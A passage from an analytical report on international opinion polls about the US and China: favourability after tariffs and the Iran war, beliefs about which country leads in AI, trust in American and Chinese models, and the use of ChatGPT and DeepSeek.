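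The remaining 12 points were lost between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The Action Plan, the export programme and the December executive order could have contributed, but the same year also included tariffs on most of the world and a war with Iran. The restrictions on Anthropic's models and the steps that followed came too late to affect Pew's results. The Rockefeller Foundation's fieldwork came after the June restrictions, but its question about leadership was new and was not about AI.

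### Tariffs, wars and Trump

None of these surveys asked people directly why their view of the US had changed. The closest Pew came was in 2026, when it asked whether people approved of how Trump was handling eight issues, none of them AI: humanitarian aid, immigration, Venezuela, Iran, the war in Ukraine, tariffs, Gaza and Greenland. Median approval ranged from 37% on humanitarian aid to 14% on Greenland. On tariffs the median was 18%, with 8% approving in Germany and 11% in Mexico.

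These answers show that people object to the policies, but they don't establish that the policies caused people to dislike the US, because someone who objects to tariffs may have disliked the country long before them. Susannah Patton of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was more definite about the cause, blaming the administration's "use of force and economic coercion" in The New York Times' *Global opinion shifts towards favouring China over the US, poll finds*.

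The evidence for the effect of military force is better. The US and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, when Pew had begun interviewing in a few countries and was about to start in the rest. Pew Research Center's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) estimated how the chance of a favourable answer changed with the date of the interview. It controlled for age, gender, education and, where available, political ideology, in case the people who answered early differed from those who answered late.

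Favourability of the US fell significantly as the weeks passed in Greece, India, Italy, Kenya, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Thailand. It did not change significantly in Germany or Spain, where opinion was already very negative. Favourability rose slightly in Pakistan, where interviewing began days before the country hosted peace talks between the US and Iran. South Koreans also became more pessimistic about their economy as energy prices climbed, so the war may have hurt America's image partly by raising fuel bills. Other events in the same weeks could have contributed, but there was no major step in AI policy between February and May.

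American AI policy is very unlikely to have caused the divide between Nigerian Muslims and Christians in their views of the US, because the same policy applied to both groups. Favourability of the US among Muslims fell from 73% in 2025 to 36% in 2026, when it was 82% among Christians. Confidence in Trump fell by 41 points among Muslims and rose by six points among Christians.

Trump's unpopularity alone may explain the low ratings in western Europe. Wike and colleagues found that confidence in him in France, Germany, Spain and the UK was slightly lower at the end of his first term than it is now. The US government declared AI dominance as its aim years after that first term.

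## Polls on who leads in AI and whose AI people trust

People's opinions of the US and China don't necessarily determine whether they use ChatGPT or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In 2026, Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries which country is ahead in AI and whose models they trust.

### Which country people think is ahead

GZERO Media (2026) lists the countries as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the UK, the US, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Public First did not poll in China. Press accounts do not identify who paid for the poll or quote its questions. Dahlkamp notes that Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.

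Public First probably surveyed people online. It did so in February 2026 for the five-country survey in Politico's *Poll* (2026), and Bezalel (2026) describes the same approach in *New polling for Tools for Humanity*. Online samples in Nigeria, India or Indonesia leave out many poorer and rural people, so the results there reflect the views of internet users better than those of the whole population.

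In 11 of the 15 countries, more people said China was ahead than said the US was. The US led only among Americans and in Japan, India and Vietnam. Wilkins gives figures for five countries in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Country | US ahead (%) | China ahead (%) | Neither answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 27 | 40 | 33 |
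| France | 27 | 40 | 33 |
| United Kingdom | 26 | 44 | 30 |
| Mexico | 36 | 49 | 15 |
| United States | 51 | 24 | 25 |

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported "a clear majority" for China in all 11 countries. That is wrong for at least four of them, where more people chose China than the US but fewer than half chose China. A third of people in Canada and France named neither country, and China has a majority there only among those who chose one of the two. In Canada, 40% chose China and 67% chose either country, which gives China 60% of that group. According to Dahlkamp, majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam put the US ahead. In Germany, 23% did.

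Dahlkamp's report appeared on June 15, three days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Public First had almost certainly finished interviewing before the ban, so these answers don't show how people reacted to it.

### Two very different American results

A week later, from June 22 to 28, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 Americans a similar question and got nearly the opposite answer. Of those surveyed, 36% said China is more advanced in developing AI, and 12% said the US is. Another 18% said the two are about equal, and 33% were not sure.

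Pew's "equally advanced" option explains only part of the difference from Public First's 51% for the US. If everyone who chose that option had picked the US instead, along with the eight points by which Pew's unsure group exceeds Public First's, the US would still have only 38%. An online sample with too many AI users would not explain the whole difference either. In Pew's survey, 16% of chatbot users put the US ahead, compared with 9% of other people, and 36% of both groups named China.

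The 39-point gap between the two organisations' American figures probably comes from differences in their samples or question wording. A change of opinion in June is a less likely explanation for Public First's high figure, because a majority of Americans in the firm's February survey also rated their country's technology above China's, including in AI. If method can shift a result by that much, a 13-point Chinese lead in Canada is not very reliable.

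Answers also differed by party. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 30% thought China was ahead and 17% thought the US was. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 43% thought China was ahead and 9% thought the US was. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to think it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI (54% to 34%), compared with 43% of all Americans.

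### Belief and the actual ranking

American companies were in fact ahead throughout this period. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. After Anthropic released Mythos, which finds software flaws that human experts had missed, JPMorganChase predicted that China would develop comparable technology, implying it had not yet done so.

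People who think the race is close have better grounds. The Next Web, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the top American and Chinese models are only a few percentage points apart on hard tests. China also makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Public First's question reportedly covered both "capability and innovation", so a respondent impressed by these cheap models might reasonably have named China without believing that its best model beats America's.

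Many respondents were probably thinking of Chinese technology in general. Politico's *Polling finds U.S. is its own biggest fan* (2026) reports that in the February survey, 55% of Germans, 54% of Canadians, 53% of Britons and 50% of French people said China has the most advanced technology, ahead of the US and the EU. China leads in electric cars, batteries and solar panels, which people can see on the street.

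### Whose models people trust

People in the Public First poll trusted models from their own country most. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) compares models from elsewhere by net trust, the percentage of people who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan ranked first at +22, the US second at +16, and China tenth at −8.

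Very different levels of trust and distrust can produce the same net trust score. A score of −8 might mean that 10% trust Chinese models and 18% distrust them, or that 40% trust them and 48% distrust them. The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, which suggests the second case is closer. Chinese models therefore have a substantial group of potential users despite their negative score.

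The Next Web reports that 19% of people outside the US distrust American models. If the +16 applied to the same people, about 35% would trust American models and nearly half would have no firm view. This is a rough estimate because the +16 may include Americans. The 19% is far below the median of 48% who distrusted the US to regulate AI in Pew's 2025 survey. The two polls covered different countries and offered different answer choices, but a gap that wide is consistent with many people separating American products from the American government.

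Japan's first place more likely reflects its general reputation than people's experience with its AI, since no Japanese chatbot has a large following abroad. In Southeast Asia, for example, Japan has long been the most popular foreign country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026).

Reputation also helps explain how people can believe that China leads in AI and still distrust its models. People can name the leader by judging ability alone, but to trust a model they also need some confidence that its maker won't hand over their data, slant the answers or switch the service off. Greater ability doesn't ease those fears and may make them worse. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, which counts against American models as well as Chinese ones.

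Cheng (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of an AI model's origin on people's ratings from the effect of its quality, which ordinary polls cannot do because real models differ in both. Participants all see the same model, but some are told that it comes from their own country, others that a rival power made it, and others that it is an international open-source project. Any difference in their ratings must therefore come from the label. In a separate experiment, Cheng found that messages presenting foreign technology as a threat to the nation significantly lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system.

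Cheng's abstract does not name the country, but it mentions a sanctioned hardware company and a celebrated home-grown AI agent, which suggest China. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* also links Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT to national identity. But China is one of the two rivals, and people in countries such as Brazil or Kenya might react quite differently to the same labels.

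### Trust in ChatGPT while opinion of the US fell

Morning Consult, an American polling company, tracks whether people trust particular brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the company's net trust figures for ChatGPT in 28 countries in spring 2026. All were positive, from +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India to +11 in the UK and +3 in Canada. Mexico and Turkey, where most people distrusted the US to regulate AI in 2025, scored +48 and +39.

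The changes over time matter more for the dispute about American policy. Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust rose by 11 points in Indonesia, five in South Korea and four in Italy, even though Pew recorded double-digit falls in favourable views of the US in all three countries over roughly the same year. Some of Morning Consult's monthly samples have only 700 people, so the smaller rises could be chance, but Laughlin found increases almost everywhere.

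ChatGPT lost about seven points in Australia and about three in Canada, which critics of US policy could cite. But it also lost a point among Americans, and Laughlin treats the trend as a wider decline in opinion of AI in English-speaking countries. Some users may also not think of ChatGPT as American, in which case the country's bad reputation would not affect the brand until someone reminded them of the connection.

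### Choosing between the two powers

Some surveys make people choose between the US and China in general, rather than on AI. In the February survey of 10,289 adults, respondents in Canada, France, Germany and the UK thought it better to depend on China than on the US, Politico reported. Public First then asked about the reason for any move towards China. Majorities in Canada and Germany, 42% in the UK and 38% in France agreed that it was happening because the US had become harder to depend on, not because China had become more reliable.

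This supports half of the critics' argument, because many people in allied countries do see American conduct as pushing them towards China. But the survey came after tariffs and threats to annex Greenland, and respondents were not asked which conduct they meant. Not everyone thought a break with America was realistic, either. In Canada, 48% said their country could and should rely less on the US, while in the UK 42% liked the idea but doubted it would work.

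The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, surveyed 2,008 people in 11 Southeast Asian countries, a group the Council on Foreign Relations describes as elites. The institute asked whether ASEAN, the region's association of states, should choose China or the United States if "forced to align itself", as worded in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*. China was chosen by 52% and the United States by 48%, according to The Star's *Asean survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* (2026). A year earlier, 52.3% had chosen the United States.

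A swing of about four points could easily come from a change in who took part. The differences between countries are more informative. Respondents in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore preferred China, while those in the Philippines, Myanmar and Vietnam preferred the US. When Public First polled the general public in three of these countries about AI, Indonesians and Singaporeans put China ahead and the Vietnamese put the US ahead, which matches those preferences. Three countries are too few to prove anything, but the match suggests that people may think the country they prefer has the better technology.

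Choosing China under pressure is also not the same as trusting it. More of the ISEAS respondents worried about China's growing influence than welcomed it, and 30.3% said interference in their countries' affairs could worsen their view of China. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia Not Choosing Sides but Options* still calls the US indispensable to the region for security, technology and investment.

### What people use

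Most people who said in a Public First poll that they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to The Next Web.

The spread of DeepSeek suggests that access and government restrictions affect which AI people use more than trust does. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American services face restrictions in these countries, or people have limited access to foreign technology, so a high share is weak evidence of trust. Few people use DeepSeek in North America and Europe, and governments have influenced its use there too. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports that Germany, Australia and the US have all tried to limit its use on security grounds.

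Africa is a better test, because American chatbots are more widely available there. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. It attributes this to DeepSeek being free and not requiring a credit card, and to promotion by Huawei and other Chinese companies through local partnerships. ClickOrlando reports that in many places where DeepSeek is common, it is the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has banned its employees from using it, so it has an interest in drawing attention to a Chinese advance.

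Africans do not seem to be choosing DeepSeek because they distrust its American alternative, ChatGPT. In Morning Consult's data, Nigeria had the highest net trust in ChatGPT of any country, and South Africa had a score of +50. Someone with a cheap phone and no credit card can trust ChatGPT but use DeepSeek because it is already installed.

American AI gained users in South Korea even as fewer South Koreans viewed the United States favorably. The share of working-age people using generative AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, and the country became one of ChatGPT's fastest-growing markets. Microsoft attributes the growth to government policy, a craze for cartoon-style images, and models' much better Korean. On questions from the national university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, the model behind the early free version of ChatGPT, scored 16, while GPT-5, released in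 August 2025, scored 100.
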